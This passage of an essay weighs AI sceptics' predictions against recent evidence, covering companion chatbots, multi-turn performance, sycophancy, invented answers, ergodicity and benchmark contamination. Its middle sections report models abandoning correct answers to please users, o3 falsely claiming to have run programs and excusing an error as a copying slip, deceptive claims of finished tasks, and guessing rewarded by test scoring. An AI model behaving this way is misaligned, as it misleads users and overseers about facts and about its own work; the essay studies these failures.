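In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith had also claimed that no sane user would form a long-term relationship with a chatbot. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied users of Replika, an AI companion app. When its makers removed erotic role play in 2023, many users felt that their companion had become someone else, and they mourned the old one. In further experiments, users of companion apps said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

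Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it longest each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how long to use it, so the chatbot may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. Either way, people become attached to chatbots. Landgrebe and Smith (2024) said that an intelligent person who talks to a chatbot knows that it isn't a conversation partner in the full sense, and can only briefly trick herself into thinking otherwise. That may be true of most Replika users, but they still grieved.

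The forecast that chatbots would become less coherent as a conversation continued has held up better. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce tested it with tasks such as writing code or solving a word problem. They split each instruction into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Across six kinds of task and 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. When the models received the same pieces in a single message, they did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so the loss came from spreading the instruction over several turns and not from the change in wording.

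Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at a full answer too early and then built on the mistake. People do this too, but they can usually recover by asking a question. The models had access to the earlier messages but used them badly, so this is not the failure Landgrebe and Smith described. The failure seems to depend on the kind of conversation. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, judges did no better when the two sides had exchanged more messages, probably because small talk rarely depends on getting every earlier detail right.

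### More conversations than stars

Landgrebe and Smith did not think ChatGPT had changed anything. In their replies in the 2024 symposium, they called it narrow AI because it can respond only to prompts related to its training material. They granted that this material is very broad, but compared the model to machine translation, which handles many languages and topics and is still narrow.

A chatbot is hardly "narrow" in the usual sense, since it can write a letter, explain a tax rule and find a fault in a program. Landgrebe and Smith use the word to describe where these abilities come from. People also learn from a finite amount of experience, so the point has force only if people can go beyond their experience in a way that chatbots can't. That is a claim about novelty, and the range of topics a chatbot can handle doesn't settle it.

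They also had a reason to deny that chatbots converse. In 2019 they had written that only a machine with AGI could manage social chat, so accepting that ChatGPT manages it would commit them to saying that it has AGI. In 2024 they said that chatbots react to what users type but cannot keep up a conversation that meets any psychologically demanding need. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested something close to this claim in a trial published in 2025. They gave 106 of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of an eating disorder four weeks with a chatbot they had trained for therapy. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, more than among people on a waiting list, and users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist. Staff watched the messages for danger, and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat,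 but it is hard to maintain that these conversations met no demanding need.

Their main argument against chatbots was based on the number of possible conversations. After a few turns, there are more possible sequences of remarks and replies than stars in the galaxy, and a few turns later, more than stars in the universe. Nobody could collect training data for all of them, so they concluded that nobody could train a model to converse.

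The arithmetic is right. Suppose there are 100 plausible things to say at each turn. Then there are

$$100^n = 10^{2n}$$

possible conversations of $n$ turns. After six turns that is $10^{12}$, several times the number of stars in our galaxy, and after twelve it is $10^{24}$, about the highest common estimate for the observable universe. Companies train large models on something like $10^{13}$ words. If all of that consisted of eight-turn conversations of about 130 words each, it would include fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible ones.

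But the number of possible cases does not determine how many a learner has to see. Allowing leading zeros, there are $10^{20}$ numbers of 20 digits, so there are $10^{40}$ pairs to add. No child has seen more than a tiny fraction of these pairs. A child who knows the method adds the digits one column at a time from the right, carrying a one when needed. Each column has only $10 \times 10 \times 2 = 200$ possible cases, so 200 facts and a rule for moving left are enough for all $10^{40}$ sums.

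Networks can find rules without anyone writing them down. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where a sum that reaches 113 starts again from zero. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer the rest almost perfectly. They found that it represented the numbers as positions on circles and added them by rotation, so its success did not depend on having seen every pair. But networks that learn to add short numbers often fail on longer ones, so a network may also find a rule that works only on cases close to its training examples.

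Conversation is much less regular than addition, and Landgrebe and Smith would say that this is their point. But they accept that language models capture the "most frequent, regular patterns" in their training text, so the disagreement is about how much of conversation consists of such patterns. These patterns seem to be enough for a quarter of an hour of small talk between strangers. Nobody has comparable evidence about the police officer at the road accident, who has to find words for the particular people involved.

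Landgrebe and Smith had argued that a machine has no life history, only a cover story that a patient questioner would see through. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to imitate one of its authors, which could search ten years of that author's private messages for material. Friends and colleagues chatted for up to ten minutes with two partners and had to say which was the author.

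When the other partner was a friend who was also pretending to be the author, the judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the other partner was the real author, they chose the author in 13 of 20. As Wellyanto and colleagues say, neither figure differs reliably from chance in such a small sample. The rules also made the system's task easier, because everyone had to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the organisers disqualified players who asked personal questions to catch the impersonator. The experiment therefore tested whether a system can copy a person's manner, and left out the shared memories Landgrebe and Smith had in mind.

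### How the predictions fared

Of the two 2019 forecasts about machines at work, the one about customer requests looks right. In early 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that, by its own count, its chatbot had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, though in 2025 Klarna began hiring people for the job again. The forecast about critical systems is harder to judge. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but its cars also rely on detailed maps and on remote staff who can advise them, so one can argue that they don't run on machine learning alone.

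| Forecast in 2019 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Social chatbots will give themselves away at once. | Failed in writing. Most listeners still recognise machines in speech. |
| Their replies will become less coherent as the conversation continues. | Partly held. Laban and colleagues measured a clear decline on tasks, but judges in Turing tests did not benefit from longer games. |
| No sane user will form a long-term relationship with one. | Failed. |
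| Reinforcement learning cannot produce convincing dialogue. | Failed. It is one stage in training the chatbots that pass, after they have learned to predict text. |
| Automated systems will satisfy a double-digit percentage of customer requests. | Held, though the evidence comes mostly from companies. |
| Machine learning alone cannot run cars or intensive care units. | Too vague, because almost every real system includes something else. |
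| Nobody will have enough data for open conversation. | Too vague. They never said how much would be enough. |
| More computing power will not produce intentions or consciousness. | Too vague. Researchers have no agreed test for either. |

### Telling a belief from a fact

Cantwell Smith made fewer forecasts about behaviour, but some of his conditions for judgment have observable consequences. A system with judgment has to tell appearance from reality and correct its picture of the world when that picture is wrong. It should therefore be able to distinguish what someone believes from what is true.

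In November 2025 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford published a test of this in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, with 13,000 questions and 24 language models. In one task, a user states a belief, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is yes, because she has just said so. Models often answered no, because the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon.

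GPT-4o correctly answered 98.2% of questions about what the user believed when the belief was true, but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models did much better when the false belief was someone else's. The newer models correctly answered 95% of questions about a third person's false beliefs, compared with 62.6% about the user's.

The models failed here to distinguish a belief from a fact, but they may be able to, since they did so when the belief was James's or Mary's. A likely explanation is that developers train chatbots to correct users' mistakes, and the chatbots do this even when the user has asked something else. If so, further training could reduce the error. Cantwell Smith would not have found this reassuring, because someone who understands what a belief is can distinguish it from a fact no matter who holds it.

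Chatbots also defer to users when they should defer to the facts. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that five AI assistants often apologised and abandoned a correct answer when a user merely asked whether they were sure. The researchers traced part of this to the human preference data used in training, in which people tended to favour answers that matched their own views. A reward based on people's approval trains a machine to defer to people, which is not always the same as deferring to the facts.

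### Invented answers and unfinished work

The best-known failure of chatbots is that they make things up. In 2023 two lawyers in New York submitted a legal brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, its reply was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explained why such inventions persist. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses can only gain, as a student can in a multiple-choice exam, and developers choose models that do well on tests. The researchers suggested charging for errors. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

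$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, an error costs three points, and it pays to answer only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

OpenAI reported results for two of its models on a set of difficult factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The usual scoring counts only right answers, so it rates the older model slightly higher. The newer model made about a third as many errors, though it was still wrong more often than right. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, a model that declined every question would beat both.

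A supporter of Cantwell Smith could say that this proves his point. The model guesses when the scoring rewards guessing and declines when it rewards declining, so the truth matters to whoever sets the scoring, not to the model. An opponent could say that people also learn to admit ignorance because others reward them for it and punish them for bluffing. But most people come to mind being wrong even when nobody will find out, and the scores don't show whether a model could too.

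Models also report work they have not done. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research group, examined an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have run a program to get its answer, although it could not run programs. When a user pointed out that a number it had presented as a tested prime was not prime, its reply attributed the error to a slip in copying. Later that year OpenAI reported a test in which it removed the images from questions about them. o3 confidently described the missing image 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. In a sample of ordinary use, OpenAI counted deceptive answers, including false claims to have finished a task, in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. These are OpenAI's figures for its own products, but they suggest that the rate can fall quickly without a change in the kind of system.

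This is a problem for anyone who cites such mistakes as evidence that machines lack judgment. If the mistakes become rare, the argument rests on Cantwell Smith's claim that nothing is at stake for the machine.

### What is at stake for a chatbot

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who knew Cantwell Smith for over 30 years, took up this question at a symposium in his honour. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, she lists what reckoning has achieved since his book came out, including gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code and fluent conversation, but she thinks his 2019 verdict still holds. In her view, chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake.

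Mitchell's more original point is about registration, the work of dividing the world into objects and properties. She says language models receive the world "on a silver platter" because the people who wrote their training text had already divided it up. For example, a model trained on medical notes has learned what nurses and doctors found worth writing down.

This is a good description of how language models learn, but it doesn't separate them from people as cleanly as she suggests. Children also get most of their categories from the people who talk to them. But a child can look at the thing itself and find that the word doesn't fit, which a model trained only on text can't do. Newer models also take in images and sound, and some act on computers and see the results, so the difference has become one of degree. It would be decisive only if comparing a description with its object requires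 caring about the object, which is the step Cantwell Smith explained least in his argument.

Accountability is clearer, because courts have had to deal with it. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. When he claimed the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal could not have taken anything from the chatbot, and blaming it would have made no sense.

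Cantwell Smith had feared that people would rely on reckoning where they need judgment. A New York lawyer who teaches a course on AI and litigation commented on Mitchell's post that law firms were already doing this by using AI tools on problems that demand judgment, and that lawyers were still citing invented cases in filings without checking them. Those lawyers are capable of judgment and failed to use it, so their conduct also supports Pamuk's point that having a person in charge does not guarantee a careful decision.

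## 2025–2026: the argument restated in terms of ergodicity

Routledge published the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in April 2025. Its core argument is unchanged from the 2022 edition, but Landgrebe and Smith now apply it to large language models and add a chapter arguing that physics can model little of nature. They also argue against the idea that people might be living in a computer simulation, and they propose renaming AI ethics the "ethics of human uses of AI".

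The new edition also covers practical intelligence, or knowing how to do something as opposed to knowing that something is true. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced this distinction, and Polanyi's tacit knowledge is largely knowing how. In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith published a short follow-up paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, which restates their case in terms of probability theory.

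### Knowing how

*LLMs and practical knowledge* (Smith 2024) explains why practical intelligence matters for AGI. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that an AI smarter than the smartest human would arrive by 2025. The psychologist Gary Marcus offered him a million-dollar bet against this, which Musk did not take. Marcus listed things ordinary people can do that he thought no AI would manage by the end of 2025, such as driving off-road without a map, learning to ride a mountain bike on forest trails, and babysitting in an unfamiliar home. Smith points out that all of these take know-how, which people show in what they do rather than in sentences or rules. Speaking takes know-how too. English speakers use a voiced "th" in "this" and a voiceless one in "thing", and few are aware of it.

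Robots were not yet trusted to look after children when Marcus's deadline passed, so his list was a good guide to what would come slowly. But in the October paper Landgrebe and Smith say that machines can never acquire practical intelligence, because "no pertinent training data could ever be made available". The "th" example counts against this. Text-to-speech programs pronounce both sounds correctly, and they learned to do so from recordings of people who mostly could not have stated the rule. Recordings of a skill in use are pertinent data, and so are a robot's own failed attempts. Such data are much scarcer than text, and a film of a cyclist leaves out the forces she feels, which may be enough to explain why robots lag behind chatbots.

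Smith also uses Polanyi's example of trainee radiologists, who at first can't see in an X-ray what the lecturer is talking about. They learn to see it partly by listening to her, but they can follow her only as they learn to see. Smith concludes that AI based on a "purely rational and discursive conception of human knowledge" will not come close to such achievements. That is a fair criticism of symbolic AI, but it is less clear how it applies to a network that learns from images and has no such conception built in.

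In the same paper, Smith concedes that "language production and interpretation" is among the very few intellectual tasks at which narrow AI has already succeeded. In 2019 he and Landgrebe had argued that machines would fail at language. About a page after this concession, he writes that every conversation is a complex system, for which nobody can collect representative data. The two statements are compatible only if conversing takes much more than producing and interpreting language. He thinks nobody can collect such data because data about a complex system never have a distribution that represents how the system will behave in future. The October paper tries to make this reason precise.

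### Averages over time and averages over possibilities

Landgrebe and Smith rely on the theory of ergodicity, using a theorem that the American mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931. Take a system with a set of possible states, a rule $T$ that moves it from one state to the next, and a probability $\mu$ for each group of states, which the rule leaves unchanged. A group of states $A$ is invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves and one that starts outside never enters. The system is ergodic if every invariant group has probability 0 or 1:

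$$T^{-1}(A) = A \;\Rightarrow\; \mu(A) \in \{0, 1\}$$

A clock hand that starts on a random hour and jumps one hour at a time visits every hour, so the process is ergodic. If the hand jumps two hours at a time and starts on an even hour, it stays on even hours forever. The even hours are then an invariant set with probability one half, so the process is non-ergodic.

Birkhoff proved that in an ergodic system the average along one history equals the average over all possible states. For any quantity $f$ with a finite average, and practically any starting point $x$,

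$$\frac{f(x) + f(Tx) + \dots + f(T^{n-1}x)}{n} \;\longrightarrow\; E[f] \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows}$$

A clock hand that jumps one hour at a time averages 6.5 in the long run, wherever it starts. A hand that jumps two hours at a time averages 7 if it starts on an even hour and 6 if it starts on an odd one, although the average over all starting points is still 6.5.

Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a bottle of water at rest. They say its molecules move ergodically, which means that each will at some time return to exactly the same position. But a system can return to its starting point without being ergodic, as the clock hand that jumps two hours does. They add that the motion becomes non-ergodic if someone heats or shakes the bottle. That does not follow either. In 2006 Martin Hairer and Jonathan Mattingly proved that a standard two-dimensional model of a fluid under random stirring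 is ergodic, so a system can have a constant supply of energy and still be ergodic.

Their second example is better. They take it from the physicist Ole Peters, who has argued that economists neglect the difference between the two kinds of average. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

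so the average wealth of all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a single player who goes on playing wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. Her growth factor per round is therefore

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$$

and she loses about 5% a round. The table shows what happens to players who start with 100 dollars.

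| Rounds | Average over all possible players | Player with as many wins as losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about one player in seven has more than she started with. A few players with enormous winnings pull up the average, so anyone who judged the gamble by that average would be badly wrong about her own prospects.

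But the gamble is easy to model, and a player who understands it can profit. If she stakes only a quarter of her wealth each round, she multiplies it by 1.125 when she wins and by 0.9 when she loses. Her growth factor is then $\sqrt{1.125 \times 0.9} \approx 1.006$, so she gains about 0.6% a round. Gamblers have known this rule since 1956 as Kelly's criterion. Peters says so himself, in a passage that *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) quotes against him. Machines can learn to play this way too. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average over many possible runs, which in this gamble leads to ruin. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) describes how a program can learn from data to transform its rewards so that it maximises its growth over one long run instead.

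Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, and that nobody should conclude from it that non-ergodic phenomena are regular. That is reasonable, but it means that complex systems must be hard to model because of something the gamble lacks. Since the gamble is non-ergodic, non-ergodicity alone can't be the obstacle.

### From averages to training data

The paper connects ergodicity to machine learning through two quantities. The empirical risk of a network $f$, written $\hat{R}_n(f)$, is its average loss on the $n$ examples people have collected, which is the number that training makes small. The true risk is the loss to expect on a new example from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that the examples came from:

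$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Engineers care about the true risk but can measure only the empirical one. The theory of learning tells them when they can rely on the measurement. Suppose they test a finished network on $n$ fresh examples and count its errors. If the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as future cases, then

$$P\big(|\hat{R}_n(f) - R(f)| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

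With 1,000 examples, the chance that the measured error rate is off by five percentage points or more is below 1.4%. This guarantee holds only if the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the system will later face.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the condition never holds where human intelligence is concerned. People and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, they say, so the distribution a system meets in use, $\mathcal{D}_1$, always differs from the one it was trained on, $\mathcal{D}_0$. They write this as

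$$\mathcal{D}_1 \cup \mathcal{D}_0 \neq \mathcal{D}_0$$

and conclude that a small empirical risk is no guarantee of future performance.

The formula is odd, because a union is an operation on sets and these are distributions. If the symbols stand for sets of cases, it means that some cases in use did not occur in training. That is true of nearly every useful network, including one that correctly labels a photograph taken this morning. If they stand for distributions, it means only that the two are not identical, and then what matters is how different they are. For a loss between 0 and 1,

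$$R_1(f) \leq R_0(f) + d(\mathcal{D}_0, \mathcal{D}_1)$$

where $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the true risks under the two distributions, and $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If a network errs 2% of the time on the old distribution and $d$ is 0.05, it errs at most 7% of the time on the new one. A small shift can therefore do only limited damage, and Landgrebe and Smith give no estimate of how large the shifts are.

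When the shift is large, the bound becomes useless, because the network may fail completely or do perfectly well. Colour and black-and-white photographs have no images in common, yet a network trained on colour photographs may recognise most of the cats in black-and-white ones. The lack of a guarantee therefore does not prove that the network will do badly, which is what Landgrebe and Smith need to show.

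### How networks fare when the data shift

Experiments show that distribution shifts often greatly reduce a network's accuracy, and that the size of the drop depends on the training. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, with a standard network trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. Both were right 76.2% of the time on ImageNet's own test. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the standard network was right 25.2% of the time and CLIP 60.2%. On paintings, cartoons and other renderings, the standard network scored 37.7% and CLIP 88.9%.

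A follower of Landgrebe and Smith would suspect that CLIP had seen many sketches and cartoons in training and so faced less of a shift. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) by training CLIP models only on natural photographs. They found that the sketches, cartoons and similar pictures in the usual training data explained a significant part of CLIP's performance. This supports the view that networks depend on having seen similar examples. It also suggests collecting more varied data, which has worked much better than the 2019 argument implied it would, although it can't supply examples of things that don't exist yet.

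### Two coins

Landgrebe and Smith treat non-ergodicity and distribution shift as if one implied the other. Suppose a box holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. Averaged over all possible histories, half the tosses are heads. In any single history, the long-run share of heads is either 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic, although the coin never changes.

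A learner who watches the tosses can easily handle this by guessing that she has the first coin if most tosses so far were heads. She is right 97% of the time after three tosses, and wrong about four times in a million after 20. The process is non-ergodic, but there is no distribution shift, because later tosses come from the same coin as earlier ones.

Distribution shift can also occur in an ergodic system. In a stable climate the seasons repeat every year, and the average temperature over a century is the same whichever month the record begins in. A network trained only on measurements from July would still predict January temperatures badly.

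Some non-ergodic systems are among the easiest to predict. A frictionless pendulum that starts with a small swing never makes a large one, so its possible states fall into separate groups, but basic physics is enough to calculate where it will be tomorrow. The October paper includes "all of inanimate nature" among the complex systems whose behaviour mathematical models cannot capture, although two years earlier Barry Smith had given the solar system as an example of a non-complex system.

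The point about the coins also applies to other processes that are mixtures of simpler ones. In *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013) observed that a single history comes from only one component of such a mixture. A learner can therefore ignore the average over all the components, because the one that produced her data will also produce her future. They proved that if some number of examples is enough to learn each component, the same number is enough for the mixture. They also noted that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had used similar reasoning to argue that weather forecasters do not need a full model of the atmosphere's dynamics. Landgrebe and Smith take the opposite view when they demand a synoptic model.

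The result covers only the average loss over the long run, so a learner may still do badly on the next step, and it assumes that people can learn each component. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) shows that for some processes, identifying which component one is in is not enough to predict well. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, also cite a known result that no method can learn to predict every ergodic process from its past, even when the process has only a few possible states and its statistics never change.

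### When the coin itself changes

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that human life is nothing like a box with two coins. In their account, the set of possible states of a complex system keeps changing, as if a coin could grow a third side. This is a much better argument, but it is about novelty. The theory of ergodicity adds little to it, because Birkhoff's theorem assumes a fixed set of states with fixed probabilities.

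Researchers have begun to work out what can be learned when the world changes. De Silva and colleagues complain, much as Landgrebe and Smith do, that the standard theory of learning largely ignores time. They replace the fixed distribution with a process that unfolds over time, and ask the learner for a sequence of predictors, one for each future moment. In one example, a 1 comes up 20% of the time on odd steps and 80% of the time on even steps. A learner who looks for one best prediction is wrong half the time, however much data she has, while one who takes account of the time step learns to alternate and is wrong only 20% of the time.

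They also give an example in which the future soon becomes unpredictable. At each step, a two-position switch has a 10% chance of staying where it is. Its next position is easy to guess, but a guess about the distant future is no better than chance. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, the lowest error any learner can achieve, with or without a brain, is about 36%.

De Silva and colleagues prove that a learner that takes time into account approaches the best possible performance if the process meets certain conditions. They also find that the large language models of the time failed at such problems. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) adds that most existing methods for dealing with change adapt after it happens and often fail to anticipate it, even when the data change in simple and predictable ways. This work supports Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of how engineers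 usually train networks, but not their conclusion, because the remedy is also a learning algorithm that a computer can run. Nobody can anticipate a change that follows no pattern, and the best anyone can do is notice it quickly and adjust.

### People in the same world

Landgrebe and Smith write that although nobody can model non-ergodic processes mathematically, the human brain can respond adequately to them "without any preparation". They call this ability intelligence.

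The phrase is hard to accept. A doctor who treated her first case of Covid-19 early in 2020 had never seen the disease, but she had spent years treating pneumonia. Her Covid-19 patients differed from those she had learned from, and she coped because much had stayed the same. If past experience can help a person in a world whose distributions keep changing, the changes do not by themselves prevent it from helping a machine.

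So Landgrebe and Smith need to name something that brains have and machines lack. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon finds a candidate in their work, which he reads as saying that people deal with the world by coupling themselves to the systems around them in ways that nobody can model well enough to reproduce in a computer. He connects this idea with several earlier thinkers, including the philosopher Tim van Gelder.

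Van Gelder's best-known example is the governor on a steam engine. The engine spins two weights on arms. When it speeds up, the weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. The governor keeps the speed steady under unpredictable changes in load without predicting anything. It shows well how someone might cope without a model of her surroundings. But the governor is a machine, and by Landgrebe and Smith's definition a logic system, so engineers can build things that couple. If intelligence is mostly coupling, failures of prediction matter much less than the October paper suggests. Landgrebe and Smith would have to say that human couplings are too complex to build. That is the old premise that an AGI must copy the organism, and the theory of ergodicity does not support it.

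### A network that fits exists

The October paper also replies to two theoretical arguments for AGI. One of these appeals to the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. Take a network with a single hidden layer,

$$g(x) = C\,\sigma(Ax + b)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\sigma$ a fixed non-linear function, and $A$, $b$ and $C$ hold the adjustable numbers. If the layer has enough units, the network can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. To see why, suppose that each unit produces a smooth step. The difference between two steps is a bump, and a large number of narrow bumps, each with the right height, can trace any curve. Some people infer that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, then a large enough network can produce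 it.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem guarantees only that suitable numbers exist, and that training on finite data may never find them. They are right, and the argument they are answering was weak. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, and nobody expects intelligence from polynomials for that reason. But the gap in the theorem does not favour either side, because it leaves open whether training will find a good network, and in practice training has found many.

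They also object that the theorem covers only bounded sets of inputs, whereas nature is open and keeps shifting, and that it assumes a stable function to approximate. The restriction to bounded inputs hardly matters for systems that work on text. A model that accepts texts up to a certain length has a finite number of possible inputs, and an article about a disease unknown in 2018 uses the same letters as any other article.

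The objection about stability is more interesting. The right answer to "How has he been?" depends on who is asking and what has happened since. An engineer can partly handle this by including the earlier conversation and today's news in the input, so that a different situation becomes a different input to the same function. This works only if the input contains everything that affects the answer. Dreyfus would have said nobody can be sure it does, since anything might be relevant.

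### Copying a brain particle by particle

The other theoretical argument comes from physics. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed that a machine can compute whatever a person can compute by following a mechanical procedure. Their thesis is about procedures, but in 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger principle about nature, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary computer can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. Landgrebe and Smith call his proposal the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

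The argument for AGI is that the brain is a finite physical system, so a quantum computer could simulate it. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes over a time $t$ according to

$$U(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar}$$

where $\hbar$ is a constant of nature and $H$, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies and interactions of all the system's parts. Given $H$ and the state of the brain now, the equation fixes its later states.

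Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They add that physics has good models only of artificial or highly idealised situations. Their main reply is that the simulation would require specifying $H$ and the starting state for about $10^{26}$ particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. (A 1.4-kilogram brain does contain about that many atoms.) Nobody can measure such a state. In 2000 the physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines pointed out that the equation governing ordinary matter is known, but that nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles.

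This rules out copying a brain particle by particle, but hardly anyone working on AI plans to do that. The argument from physics is meant only to show that no law of nature forbids it. Landgrebe and Smith accept this. They do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known", only that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions.

Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, since it would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system. But a brain isn't such a model either, and each person lives through only one history. If a computer exactly simulated a competent adult's brain and was fed sights and sounds, it would respond as she would. It would then be an AGI by their own definition, which requires only that a machine cope about as well as people do.

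### What is left of "mathematically impossible"

In 2022 Landgrebe and Smith compared their claim to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. That proof holds however much anyone knows, but their 2026 claim depends on what people can find out. They write of the "in-practice unobtainability" of the relevant models, and say they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that captures complex systems as a whole. In Rapaport's terms, this is an Epistemic Cannot. Yet in the same discussion they call their thesis universal and write that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

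In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible worlds, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen. Nobody takes this to show that people can't learn, because people don't live in an average of all possible worlds. An impossibility proof based only on how changeable the environment is would also apply to brains. To rule out machines alone, a proof would have to start from something true of every possible machine and false of people. Landgrebe and Smith's candidate is that machines can run only models that people, or training procedures people design, can construct. The dispute is over whether such models can be good enough for general intelligence.

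Their paper is dated 9 October 2026 and is too recent to have drawn a published reply. In 2024 Barry Smith wrote that he and Landgrebe had received "little response from AGI proponents", although their book had attracted many reviews. In the paper, they say they are confident that learning systems cannot acquire models that stay reliable while the distribution keeps shifting. They also predict that machines will fail tests built from unfamiliar and constantly renewed data.

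## 2025–2026: the dispute over benchmarks and novel problems

AI companies usually announce a new model with a table of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Scores on most benchmarks have risen quickly since 2022, and many people take this as evidence that machines are approaching general intelligence. In the second half of *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith reply that the scores largely reflect contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. They predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or part of a word.)

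Taken literally, this prediction has already failed, because almost any email contains sentences nobody has written before, and chatbots answer emails sensibly. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean new kinds of problem, not new sentences. That would fit Scheler's definition, by which an intelligent organism responds sensibly to a new sort of situation at once, without trial and error. Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to show that high benchmark scores depend on familiar material and that machines do badly without it.

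### What the audits found

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is a reported issue that a programmer later resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its solution satisfies hidden tests that came with the programmer's fix. The best score had reached 80.9% when OpenAI stopped reporting results in February 2026.

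OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required implementation details that the problem description did not mention. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

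OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with questions about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact correction when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description.

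Faulty tests lower scores. The flawed problems OpenAI found make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84%. Contamination raises scores. The 31 suspicious successes amount to 6% of the benchmark, and nobody knows how many of the other successes also relied partly on memory. Landgrebe and Smith are right that a score of 80% was not a reliable measure, but the audit does not show that the models had little ability to program.

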